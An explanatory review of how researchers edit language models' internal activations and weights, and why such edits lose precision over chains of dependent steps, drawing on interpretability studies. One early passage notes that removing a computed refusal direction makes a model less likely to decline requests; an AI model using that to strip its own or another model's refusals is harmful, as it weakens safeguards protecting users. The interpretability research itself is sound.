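# Internal control of language models across chains of dependent computation

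## What does it mean to control a model's computation from the inside?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. People usually influence it from the outside, by rewording the prompt or training it further. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internal workings of neural networks, also work from the inside. They stop the computation partway, change some of the numbers the network has produced, and let it continue. If the output changes as expected, they learn something about what those numbers represented. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), also describes using such edits for safety, to make a model less likely to flatter its user or comply with harmful requests.

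In many tasks, each step after the first uses the result of an earlier one. To work out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 step by step, a model needs 21 before it can get 42, and 42 before it can get 49. Such a series of steps is a chain of dependent computation, and the results before the final one, here 21 and 42, are its intermediate values. Someone who edits an intermediate value wants the later steps to use the new value.

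### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token occupies one position in the sequence. For every position the network keeps a vector, that is, a long list of numbers; the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that Shih, Winnicki and Darve edited in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) has 3,584 of them per position. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers. At each layer two components compute something from the vector and add their result to it:

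h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ, Attn is the attention component, MLP is a small network called a multi-layer perceptron, and h′_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ's attention adds its output. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream. Each component only adds to the stream, so what an early layer writes stays available to later layers unless a later addition cancels it.

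Attention moves information between positions. For each position, it computes weights over that position and all earlier ones, then copies in a weighted mixture of their information. Position 12 can therefore draw on position 5, but not the reverse. The MLP works on one position at a time, and Barez and colleagues credit it with much of the retrieval of stored facts. After the last layer, a fixed table of numbers called the unembedding matrix, W_U, turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

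A chain of dependent computation can therefore take two routes. Within a single run, an early layer can produce 21 and a later layer 42, without either number appearing in the text. Or the model can write "21" in its chain of thought, the reasoning steps it writes before its answer, and then retrieve the number through attention. On both routes, an edit at some layer and position can affect only later layers, at that position and the ones after it. Everything earlier, including the 4 and the 17, stays the same.

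### Patching, steering and ablation

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) describes internal edits in terms of causal mediation. A component inside the network is a mediator between input and output. Its indirect effect is how much some measure of the output changes when the experimenter keeps the input fixed and forces the component to a value it would not otherwise have taken. Editing methods differ mainly in where the forced value comes from and how much of the component's activation vector it replaces.

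Activation patching takes the value it inserts from another run of the model. The experimenter runs the model on a source prompt and stores its activations, then runs it on a target prompt and substitutes the stored activation at a chosen layer and position. Suppose the target is (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 and the source is (4 + 26) × 2 + 7. If the patched vector carries the sum in brackets, the model should continue from 30 and answer 67. But 67 is also the source's answer, so a patch that merely copied the finished answer would produce the same output. A better source is (4 + 26) × 3 + 1. Its answer is 91, so 67 can come only from applying the target's remaining steps to the source's 30.

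*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) applies this principle to a model that answers questions about pictures, such as which letter is inside the star. A patch might carry over the source run's answer, request, or layout of shapes. The experimenters built each pair of runs so that each of these leads to a different letter, which lets them tell from the model's output what the patch carried over.

Steering needs no second run at the moment of use. The experimenter adds a fixed direction to the residual stream:

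h ← h + αv

The vector v is the direction of the push, and the number α sets its strength. A common way to compute v is to average the activations over texts that show some behaviour and subtract the average over texts that lack it. Barez and colleagues give refusal as an example: adding the resulting direction makes a model more likely to decline a request, and removing it makes refusal less likely. The method takes little compute, and the same vector works for every prompt. However, a push may affect several features at once, and directions built from one dataset often work less well on a related task. A direction for "more refusal" also differs in kind from an instruction to make the sum exactly 30.

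Ablation takes something out. The experimenter sets a component to zero or to its average over many inputs, or removes only the part of the vector that lies along a direction w:

h ← h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

The fraction measures how much of w the vector contains, and the formula subtracts that amount. If the model then fails at a task, it probably relied on the removed information. Ablation cannot show what the model would have done with a different value, because it removes a value without supplying another. Barez and colleagues caution that the model may still use the information even if performance holds up, because a second copy or another pathway can replace the one removed.

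### Learned subspaces and edited weights

Patching a whole vector moves everything stored in it. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, tries to find the part that holds one quantity and to swap only that. It takes pairs of inputs, a base and a source, for which the experimenter knows what the output should become after the swap. It then learns a small set of directions, a subspace, by gradient descent, adjusting them until the swap produces the desired outputs. If the columns of a matrix A are perpendicular directions of unit length that span the subspace, and b and s are the base and source activations, the edit is

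b ← b + AAᵀ(s − b)

The product AAᵀ keeps only the part of the difference that lies in the subspace, so the rest of b stays fixed. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) explains this in an equivalent form. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, which *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) defines as the fraction of swaps after which the network's output matches the hypothesis. The search optimises for the same outputs that the score counts as successes, so the score means little unless it is computed on pairs that were not used in the search.

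*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) describes patching, ablation, DAS and steering within one theory. The experimenter writes down a simple algorithm with named variables, such as "first sum, then product", and maps each variable to some part of the network. The algorithm is a faithful simplification to the extent that setting a variable in it and editing the matching part of the network lead to the same result. The mapping's complexity has to be limited. Barez and colleagues report a finding by Sutter and others that a sufficiently complex mapping can fit a chosen algorithm even to a network with random weights.

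The edits described so far last for one run. Weight editing changes the network's stored parameters, so it applies to every later prompt. ROME is a standard method for changing a single fact. To find the MLP that contributes most to recalling the fact, the experimenter scrambles the input with noise, then restores the clean activations one place at a time to see where the original answer comes back. ROME then adds a matrix ΔW to the weights of that MLP. ΔW has rank one, so it is the product of one column of numbers and one row. The row responds to a particular pattern, such as the internal representation of a certain city, and the column is what the layer then adds to its output. The change should have almost no effect on inputs far from that pattern. Barez and colleagues write that, in practice, ROME and its successor MEMIT did considerable damage to models' general abilities, and that newer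 methods such as AlphaEdit have reduced it.

### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which assigns a direction inside the model to each token in the vocabulary. The same directions can be used to read the model's internal state and to change it. Once the lens is built, it requires neither the second run that patching needs nor the training pairs that DAS needs.

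The construction starts from a question of calculus. If someone nudges the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, how does the final layer respond at that position and every later one? For small nudges the answer is a matrix of derivatives, a Jacobian, in which each entry gives the change in one output number per unit change in one input number. A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to put a concept into words with the use that this prompt happens to make of it. Gurnee and colleagues keep the general tendency by averaging over a thousand prompts:

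J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_(final, t′) / ∂h_(ℓ, t) ]

E stands for the average over prompts, over positions t, and over all positions t′ from t onward. The result is one square matrix per layer, which maps a vector at layer ℓ to its typical effect on the final layer. To read a vector, they treat J_ℓ as a replacement for all the remaining layers:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

"Norm" is the model's usual rescaling of the vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The few top-ranked words are those that this activation makes the model more likely, on average, to produce at some point. An older technique, the logit lens, skips J_ℓ and applies W_U directly, which works well in late layers but poorly in early ones.

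Each row of the matrix W_U J_ℓ belongs to one token and is that token's direction in the residual stream. The swap uses two of these. Let v_s be the direction for the concept to remove and v_t the direction for the concept to put in, and place them side by side as the columns of a matrix V. The coordinates c = V†h state how much of each direction the vector h contains; V† is the pseudoinverse of V, which finds the best-fitting amounts when the two directions are not perpendicular. The function σ exchanges the two coordinates, and the edited vector is

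h + V(σ(c) − c)

If h contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 unit of "ant", then c = (5, 1), σ(c) = (1, 5), and the edit removes 4 units of "spider" and adds 4 of "ant". Gurnee and colleagues make this edit at every position and usually across a band of layers, sometimes at double strength. In their best-known example, the model has to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, and the edit changes its answer from 8 to 6.

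The formula leaves everything perpendicular to the two directions unchanged, but it can still affect other words. There are more vocabulary tokens than dimensions, so token directions overlap, and swapping "spider" and "ant" also shifts the reading of any word whose direction overlaps with either. The basic method also covers only concepts that fit in one token.

The averaging also limits the lens, because an average of many Jacobians need not resemble any of them, as Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*. They show that the lens responds to a direction in proportion to the product of three factors: how much a nudge along it affects the final layer, how steady that effect is across token positions, and how similar it is across contexts. A quantity that a model encodes differently in each context would score low on the third factor, so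 the lens could miss it even if the model depended on it. A strong response also doesn't mean that a direction makes up much of the activation. Gurnee and colleagues found that a combination of a few lens directions never accounted for more than a tenth of an activation's variance.

### What makes an edit precise

A precise edit sets one quantity to a chosen value that later steps then use, and leaves everything else the same. Suppose an experimenter wants to replace 21, the value of 4 + 17, with 30 while a model computes (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The model should hold 30 instead of 21 and go on to compute 60 and then 67. It should still multiply by 2, add 7, and write ordinary text. An edit can meet some of these requirements and fail others, for example by setting the 30 correctly but corrupting the 7.

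Mueller and colleagues name two of these demands. Counterfactual faithfulness means that an edit changes behaviour as expected, and selectivity means that a component accounts for the phenomenon of interest and as little else as possible. Barez and colleagues measure selectivity by dividing the edit's effect on the target behaviour by the sum of its effects on that behaviour and a set of control behaviours, so the score depends on which controls the experimenter chose.

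Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tests all three demands with a single expected answer. The task is column addition, and the edit changes the carry into one column. In 352 + 416 = 768, forcing a carry into the tens column should give 778. Dalton picked problems like this one, where the forced carry changes one digit and causes no further carry. Any other answer counts as a failure, even if it has the correct new digit but gets another digit wrong.

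Many experiments report only that the answer changed, which is much easier to achieve than changing it to a specific answer. Adding random noise to the activations could change 49 to 50, 12, or "the". Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, use a stricter criterion. Each of their edits implies one specific new answer, and the flip-to-target rate is the share of edits after which the model gives exactly that answer. They count any other new answer as a disruption. The flip-to-target rate still needs a baseline, because the larger of their two models gave the target answer about one time in ten even when they inserted the same activations at a random place in the text.

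If a task has only two possible answers, any change in the model's answer is a change to the target, so we cannot use the flip-to-target rate to tell whether an intervention controlled the model's computation or damaged it.

An edit might produce the target answer by pushing the output straight towards "67", without the model ever doubling 30. To test for this, we can keep the edit and change the steps that follow. With 30 in place, "× 2 + 7" should give 67 and "× 3 + 1" should give 91. An edit that only favours "67" will fail the second. By Shih and colleagues' standard, an edit has changed the state of a computation only when a later operation uses the edited value as that state.

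### Decodable quantities and used quantities

To find a quantity inside a model, researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input and predicts, for example, whether a carry is 0 or 1. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the quantity is decodable. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) calls decodability a property of the reader. Testing whether the model itself uses the quantity requires an intervention.

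Information can be readable from a model's activations without giving control over its output. Dalton's probes recovered carries well at every layer, yet steering along the probes' directions did not control the carry, DAS rarely did, and patching produced the expected complete answer in none of 64 test pairs. Gurnee and colleagues found a case where the model's use of a representation depends on the task. They gave a model a passage in Spanish, and the word "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever they asked about the passage. Swapping it for "French" changed which language the model named and which author it gave as an example of that language's literature, but when asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote in fluent Spanish.

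A quantity can also control one output and have almost no effect on another. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* reports an exploratory experiment that replaced a model's full internal state at one layer partway through its written reasoning. The replacement strongly controlled which answer the model mentioned next, but the final answer changed in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without any edit.

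A failed edit is harder to interpret than a successful one. Dalton's experiment doesn't distinguish between several possible explanations for its null results. The model may spread the carry over many places or store it in a curved form that straight directions miss. The edits may have gone to the wrong layer, or the search for a subspace may have stopped before finding a good one. The model may also add numbers without anything that corresponds to a carry.

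### Upstream and downstream depth

An edited value has a place in its chain, and two numbers describe it. Upstream depth is the number of earlier steps on which the value depends. Downstream depth is the number of later steps between the value and the answer. Take a four-step calculation, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 − 9, with the steps in the order written:

| Edited value | Upstream depth | Downstream depth |
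|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0 | 3 |
| 42 | 1 | 2 |
| 49 | 2 | 1 |
| 40 (the answer) | 3 | 0 |

The two depths could interfere with an edit for different reasons. When a value has high upstream depth, the many steps that produced it leave traces in the model that remain after the edit. When it has high downstream depth, the edit has to carry through many later operations. In a chain of fixed length the two depths add up to a constant, so moving the edit one step later raises one and lowers the other. Separating their effects requires varying the chain's length. An experimenter can vary downstream depth alone by adding steps at the end and always editing the first value, or upstream depth alone by adding steps at the front and always editing the value just before the answer.

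Few studies separate the effect of upstream depth, the number of steps before an edit, from that of downstream depth, the number after it. A two-hop question like the one about the spider has a single intermediate value, with no steps before it and one after, so neither depth varies. Dalton deliberately keeps downstream depth short by confining the effect of a carry to one digit. Shih and colleagues vary downstream depth by editing one state and following the consequences through the next three. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane edit every step in chains of two to six lookups but report the results by total chain length. Their figure for six-step chains therefore averages over edits at every position, from the first step, which has five steps after it, to the last, which has five before it. If such a figure falls as chains get longer, either depth could be responsible.

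## Why would an edit lose precision in a chain of dependent steps?

Suppose a model is computing (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, which is 49, and an experimenter changes the intermediate value 21 to 31. If the later steps use the new value, the model gets 62 and then 69. An answer of 49 means the edit had no effect on the result, and any answer other than 49 or 69 means the edit disrupted the computation.

Even an answer of 69 leaves some doubt, because changing 42 to 62 also produces it. An edit aimed at the sum might really have altered the product, or simply made the token "69" more likely. Changing the multiplier to 3 separates an edited sum from an edited product:

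| What the edit does | Answer with × 2 + 7 | Answer with × 3 + 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49 | 70 |
| Changes the sum to 31 | 69 | 100 |
| Changes the product to 62 | 69 | 69 |
| Makes "69" more likely as an answer | 69 | 69 |

The last two rows still look alike. Changing the final step to + 1 tells them apart, since an edited product then gives 63.

### Ways around an edited value

Editing the 21 leaves the 4 and the 17 unchanged. A later layer may recompute 21 from them, and if the doubling uses the recomputed sum, the answer returns to 49. Within one run of a standard transformer, this re-derivation requires a later layer that has also learned to add, because each layer has its own weights. But the model runs all its layers again for every token it writes, and the 4 and the 17 are in the prompt each time.

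A parallel route avoids the edited value without recomputing it. The model might double 4 and 17 separately, then add 8 and 34 to get 42. Even if it also holds 21 somewhere, changing that 21 would not affect the product. Or the model might estimate the size of the answer by one route and work out its last digit by another. Changing 21 to 31 is a poor test for this because the original answer, 49, and the correct answer after the edit, 69, end in the same digit. Changing 21 to 34 is a better test because the answer should become 75, and an answer of 79 would suggest that only the estimate of size had changed.

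Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, compares such redundancy to two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken it, so a test that removes one rock at a time would find no effect from either. Mueller expects that redundant parts of a network more often each add a share of the effect. Editing only one of them could then leave the later steps with a mixture of the original and edited values. If two routes contributed equally, one with 21 and the other with 31, the doubling might start from about 26 and the answer would be 59.

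An edit can also miss copies of a value, because attention copies information between token positions. The model may compute 21 at the closing bracket and then copy it to the position of the "2" or the equals sign. Editing only the bracket position after that leaves the copy unchanged. An edit can also come after the model has used the value. If the model doubles the sum at layer 15, replacing the sum at layer 18 doesn't change the doubled result, even if a probe at layer 18 can still find 21.

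Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, measured how quickly the important position moves. They corrupted part of a model's input, restored the clean activations at chosen positions, and recorded how much the correct token's score changed. In a ten-layer model they had trained on number sequences, restoring a corrupted position at the first layer had about 20 times the effect of restoring an uncorrupted one. By the fourth or fifth layer, restoring an uncorrupted position had the larger effect, and restoring the corrupted ones did almost nothing. In the late layers, nearly all of the effect was at the final position, where the model produces its answer. Pretrained models showed the same shift, at depths that varied with the task. Garg and Beck corrupted inputs and did not edit intermediate values, but an edit at the closing bracket would also have little effect if the content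 there had already moved to another position.

One response is to widen the edit. Replacing the residual stream at every position of a layer leaves no old copy or untouched input for later layers to read, but it also replaces the 2 and the 7, so the edit no longer changes just one quantity. A narrower edit is more precise but leaves more of the original run, from which the model can restore the old value.

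### Re-derivation in looped transformers

The most direct evidence of re-derivation comes from models that repeat layers. A looped transformer applies the same layers several times before it outputs a token, so the layers that computed a value in one loop can compute it again in the next. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, edited two looped transformers, Ouro and Huginn. Ouro, with 2.6 billion parameters, runs its 48 layers four times, and its developers trained it to have a readable prediction at the end of every loop. Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters, repeats a core of four layers and feeds an encoding of the input back in at each repetition. In these experiments it repeated the core 16 times. Wang and Reid ran the same tests on Qwen3.6-27B, a standard transformer with 64 layers.

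Their main test uses prompts whose answer depends on an intermediate concept (a country, month, animal or number). They replace that concept with another along Jacobian-lens directions and count how often the model gives the answer the new concept implies. They edit every token position, so no copy of the old concept can remain at another position in the edited layers. In Huginn, each lens works only near the recurrence they fitted it for, so they edit in windows, each with its own lens.

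| Model | Where the edit applies | Target answers, of 192 | Countries, of 48 | Months, of 48 | Animals, of 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Layers 24–48 | 80 (42%) | – | – | – |
| Ouro | Loops 2, 3 and 4 | 73 (38%) | 33 | 16 | 24 |
| Ouro | Loop 2 only | 40 (21%) | 31 | 0 | 9 |
| Ouro | Loop 4 only | 48 (25%) | 30 | 12 | 6 |
| Ouro | Loops 2, 3 and 4, double strength | 14 (7%) | 10 | 0 | 4 |
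| Huginn | Last three windows | 25 (13%) | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| Huginn | Last window only | 25 (13%) | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| Huginn | Second-to-last window only | 5 (3%) | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Huginn | Last three windows, double strength | 2 (1%) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The remaining 48 trials changed a number, and none of them produced the target answer in the two looped models, so these percentages may not apply to arithmetic.

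In Ouro, Wang and Reid found that an edit made only in loop 2 succeeded about half as often as one repeated in every remaining loop. When the loop 2 edit failed, the new answer had typically risen to rank 7 among all tokens by the end of that loop. By the end of loop 4 it had fallen to rank 44 and the original answer was back at rank 1, so the later loops had undone the edit's initial effect. Edits made only in loop 4 had no later loops to undo them, but the failed ones came too late to displace a settled answer. The original answer was already at rank 1 when that loop began, and the edit raised the new one only to about rank 11. An edit made only in loop 3 succeeded in 29% of trials. The uncertainty is too large to rank the three single-loop edits, but the loop 2 edit clearly did worse than the repeated edit.

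Wang and Reid also removed directions without replacing them and counted how many previously correct answers stayed correct. In the table, "early" means loop 2 in Ouro and the second-to-last window in Huginn.

| What they removed | Where | Qwen, of 36 | Ouro, of 42 | Huginn, of 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The concept's direction | Everywhere | 26 | 30 | 17 |
| The concept's direction | Early only | – | 42 | 28 |
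| The concept's direction | Last loop or window only | – | 32 | 17 |
| The ten best-fitting directions | Everywhere | 23 | 0 | 1 |
| The ten best-fitting directions | Early only | – | 6 | 27 |
| The ten best-fitting directions | Last loop or window only | – | 0 | 0 |
| The answer's direction | Everywhere | 19 | 8 | 0 |
| An unrelated word's direction | Everywhere | 36 | 42 | 28 |
| Ten random word directions | Everywhere | 35 | 37 | 26 |

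Removing the concept's direction in Ouro's loop 2 did not make any correct answers wrong. Wang and Reid attribute this to later loops re-deriving the concept, although the same result would also occur if the model kept the information along other directions in loop 2. The rank measurements are better evidence for re-derivation because they show that the edit initially took effect. Removing ten directions in loop 2 left only 6 of 42 answers correct, so the later loops could not rebuild the concept once enough of the surrounding information was gone.

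Edits to Huginn's state act only within about two recurrences. Editing the last window alone gave exactly the same counts as editing all three, and an edit one window earlier had almost no effect. Two further experiments suggest that edits fade because the model receives the input again at each recurrence. When Wang and Reid cut off the input from recurrence 8 onward, the median rank of the unspoken answer fell from 11 to 2,749 within one recurrence, and then to chance. When they instead left the state alone and switched the input to that of a different prompt, the output changed to the new prompt's answer in all 30 configurations, even when they made the switch at recurrence 12, though they used only three pairs of prompts. Huginn keeps a concept available for 16 recurrences by recomputing it from the input, and this recomputation soon overrides an edit to the state.

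These results come from a suite of eleven kinds of test. Three others show how much the outcome depends on what the model has to do with the edited concept:

| Test | Qwen | Ouro | Huginn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a concept that the model is about to name; the new one enters its top five words | 69% | 80% | 98% |
| Insert an unrelated concept and ask the model to report it; it becomes the top word | 0% | 31% | 0% |
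| Replace the middle concept of a two-hop question; the model gives the target answer | 47 of 90 | 26 of 90 | 5 of 90 |
| The same two-hop questions without an edit; the model answers correctly | 57 of 90 | 43 of 90 | 25 of 90 |

Huginn nearly always named the new concept when naming it was the whole task, but almost never carried it through one further step. Part of that gap comes from a lack of ability, because Huginn answered fewer than a third of the two-hop questions correctly even without an edit. The three models differ in size and training as well as in looping, so the study can't isolate the cause of their different results. It also doesn't show how often re-derivation undoes edits in standard transformers, which don't repeat their layers within a run.

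### Compensation by later layers

Later layers can also weaken an edit without recomputing the original value. Researchers first noticed this when removing parts of a model changed its output less than expected. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) had a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model complete factual sentences, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. Often a single later attention layer then contributed more to the original answer. Late MLPs that normally lower the score of the leading answer also lowered it less. At middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score, which the researchers described as the model actively repairing itself.

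Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, explain the same observations without any repair. They gave four models pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed in a single detail, and asked for a verdict. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting this core signal, they set it to a series of values λ, from +1 for its normal value, through 0 for the midpoint between the two statements, to −1 for the value it takes on the opposite statement. They then measured how much each later direction r supported the original verdict:

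E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

The term own_r is the part of r's contribution that doesn't depend on the core, and γ_r is a fixed slope. If γ_r is negative, r is a counterweight even in the untouched model, opposing the core signal more strongly as the signal grows. Deleting the core signal also removes this opposition, which looks in a before-and-after comparison like another component compensating for the loss. In Gemma, for example, one counterweight's contribution to the original verdict moved from −2.1 to +3.9 as the core signal weakened and then reversed.

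Of the 81 later directions that the core could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines to the contributions at three values of λ, and these lines also predicted the contributions at values in between. If a component had switched on only after damage, its contribution would have stayed flat and then jumped. Their evidence covers a true-or-false verdict at one token position, plus a smaller check on a different task in GPT-2 Small.

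If counterweights behave this way in general, they are more of a problem for deletion than for replacement. When an edit gives the model exactly the signal that a natural 31 would produce, the counterweights oppose it as much as they would oppose a natural 31, and the later steps already work with that amount of opposition. The remaining support for 21 comes from own_r, which can include information that arrives by other routes. The resistance would then come from parallel routes rather than a repair mechanism.

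Layers also oppose each other on ordinary text. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer's contribution on average partly reversed the previous layer's, with a cosine similarity of about −0.2. The reversals were especially frequent at numbers, dates and punctuation. Scaling up one layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more, roughly linearly, until the contribution reached about double its original size.

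Whether the next layer opposes a small nudge Δ depends on the nudge's direction. The layer adds approximately JΔ, where J is its Jacobian. Along some directions, JΔ was close to −Δ, so the layer cancelled the nudge almost completely. Along others, JΔ was about 0.5Δ, so the nudge grew. How much of an edit survives could therefore depend on which directions it uses. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this cancellation is why steering often needs very large pushes, but they did not test steering.

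### Activations outside the natural range

In the looped models, doubling the strength of the swap reduced the target answers from 73 to 14 in Ouro and from 25 to 2 in Huginn, so the original edits were clearly not limited by being too weak. Wang and Reid did not measure whether the stronger edits produced unnatural activations.

Edits of ordinary strength can also create activations that the model never produces by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural activations for some class fill a disc of radius r. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) lie on its edge. A patch that takes the first coordinate from one and the second from the other produces (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and so outside the disc. They show that if an experimenter patches enough pairs, this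 happens for every shape except a box aligned with the coordinates. They also compare natural and edited activations for three common methods: adding the average difference between two classes, reconstructing activations with a sparse autoencoder (a network that breaks them into many separate features), and distributed alignment search. All three produce activations that differ measurably from the natural ones.

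Some of these differences are harmless, because later layers may ignore them. If a later layer uses only the sign of a number, changing it from 3 to 5 makes no difference. Other differences produce the expected output by a route the network doesn't normally use, which can't be seen from the output alone. Grant and colleagues built a small network that outputs class A when the sum of three hidden units is positive. They took an input from class B, represented as (0, 0, 1, 0), and added the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The network switched to class A, but the positive score came entirely from the third unit, which is inactive for every natural member of both classes. When they moved the edited activation back into the natural region for class A, the network no longer switched.

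An extended version of this network shows why such edits might fail later in a chain. It adds a third possible output, class C, and an input that represents the context. No natural input gives class C while the context value is below 1. The edited activation correctly gives class A at low context values, but it gives class C from 0.75 upward. Every later step in a chain is a new context, so after an edit that sets a value to 31, a model could correctly double it to 62 and the edit could still interfere with the addition of 7.

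Editing an intermediate value unavoidably puts the model in a somewhat unnatural state. For example, if an edit changes the sum of 4 + 17 from 21 to 31, the model holds 4, 17 and 31 together, which it never does in an unedited run. The later an intermediate value comes in a chain, the more traces of earlier steps can conflict with the edit.

Grant and colleagues reduced the problem with an extra term in the training of distributed alignment search, which they call the counterfactual latent loss. For each edit, they collect natural activations that already have the intended combination of values and average them. The new term penalises the edited activation for its distance from that average:

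total loss = ε · (distance from the natural average) + (error in the expected output)

The number ε sets the weight given to naturalness. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, small values of ε brought the edited activations closer to natural ones without lowering the success rate. In an artificial task, using only the distance term reduced the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and the resulting edits worked better on classes they had not been trained on.

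For the calculation above, the method would need activations from problems such as (14 + 17) × 2 + 7, where the sum is 31. It pulls edits towards natural activations in general, and Grant and colleagues have no reliable way to tell which of the remaining differences do harm. Whether a difference does harm also depends on what the experimenter wants to claim. In slides on the same work, Grant and colleagues distinguish finding *a* pathway that does something from finding *the* pathway that does it. An unnatural edit can support the first claim, but the second requires that the model also use that pathway without intervention.

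### Does the loss compound with every step?

If each link in a chain preserves an edit with probability p, independently of the others, the edit survives n links with probability pⁿ. At p = 0.9, the chance of surviving ten links is about 35%, and at p = 0.99, the chance of surviving a hundred links is about 37%. By this formula, an edit that looks reliable over one or two steps would usually fail over a long chain.

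The formula assumes that every link can lose the edit, and that surviving earlier links doesn't change the edit's chance of surviving the next. But if the model has already doubled 31 to 62, and the last step reads only the 62, then adding 7 is an ordinary addition, no more likely to go wrong than in an unedited run. In that case the edit can fail only when it is written, because normal computation carries the new value through the later steps. If w is the probability that the write succeeds and a is the model's usual accuracy per step, the chance of the right final answer after n steps is w·aⁿ. With w = 0.65 and a = 0.999, that chance is still 0.59 after a hundred steps.

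In Ouro, some edits lasted through the later loops and others didn't. When Wang and Reid wrote a new country once, in loop 2, the model gave 31 target answers out of 48, compared with 33 when they rewrote it in every remaining loop, so the later loops mostly kept the edit. For months, a single write produced no target answers, while rewriting produced 16. The lens directions for months overlap more than those for countries, which might explain the difference. However, the directions for animals overlap about as little as those for countries, and a single write still produced only 9 target answers, compared with 24 with rewriting. Loops are also an imperfect stand-in for links in a chain, because they process the same problem again and don't each take a new step.

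An average success rate can also mislead when some edits are more robust than others. Suppose nine edits in ten survive any number of links, while the tenth fails at the first. The success rate after one link is 0.9, which matches the formula. After ten links it is still 0.9, but the formula gives 0.9^10, or about 0.35.

An edit may also fail to change the answer even though each link in the chain works when tested alone. In Mueller's example, a hiker sees a boulder rolling down the mountain, ducks, and survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking saved the hiker, but the hiker would also have lived if no boulder had rolled. In the calculation, changing 21 might change the product at one position, and changing that product might change the answer, but the edit to 21 might also alter another route that cancels the effect. An edit is more likely to reach the answer if there is a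 bottleneck, an intermediate value that every path from the edit to the answer passes through. Mueller sees no reason to expect bottlenecks at the level of single neurons or attention heads.

Experimenters can tell whether an edit is at risk at every step or only when it is first written by measuring success at several chain lengths, both with and without the edit. If each step has the same independent chance of losing the edit, the ratio of edited to unedited success shrinks by the same factor with each added step. If the edit can fail only when it is first written, the ratio starts below one and stays level.

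## Can the unspoken middle step of a factual question be changed?

To complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal and then recall how many legs it has. Researchers call this a two-hop question, and the unspoken middle item, here "spider", the bridge entity. Two-hop questions are the shortest chains in which an experimenter can edit an intermediate value and see whether a later step uses it.

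The spider-to-ant swap in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* changed this answer from 8 to 6. But 6 is a common small number that a damaged model might also produce, so the example is weak evidence without a count of how often the swap works across many prompts.

### Earlier work on the middle step

Biran and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, asked why models that know both facts often fail to combine them. They patched the hidden state from a later layer back into an earlier one, which gave the model more layers to process it. This corrected some of the wrong answers. They concluded that a model may identify the bridge entity too late, after the layers that could have supplied the second fact have run.

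Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, edited the bridge entity itself. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered Austin. When they replaced the model's internal features for Texas with features for California, it answered Sacramento, which would be an unlikely result if the edit had merely damaged the model. The spider experiment makes the same kind of edit using Jacobian-lens directions, on enough prompts to give a success rate.

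### How often the swap works

Gurnee and colleagues used 50 two-hop prompts. For each one, they replaced the bridge entity with a random item from the same category. They counted the swap as a success only if the answer implied by the new item became the model's most likely output.

| Model | Target answer ranked first |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70% |

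With 50 prompts, each figure has a margin of error of about plus or minus 13 percentage points, so the gap between Haiku and the two larger models could be due to chance. The same work reports a success rate of 88% when the model only has to name the item it is thinking of, such as a sport. That test counts a swap as successful if it brings the new item into the top five outputs. The two-hop test requires first place, so the difference between 88% and 70% doesn't measure how much the extra hop reduces control.

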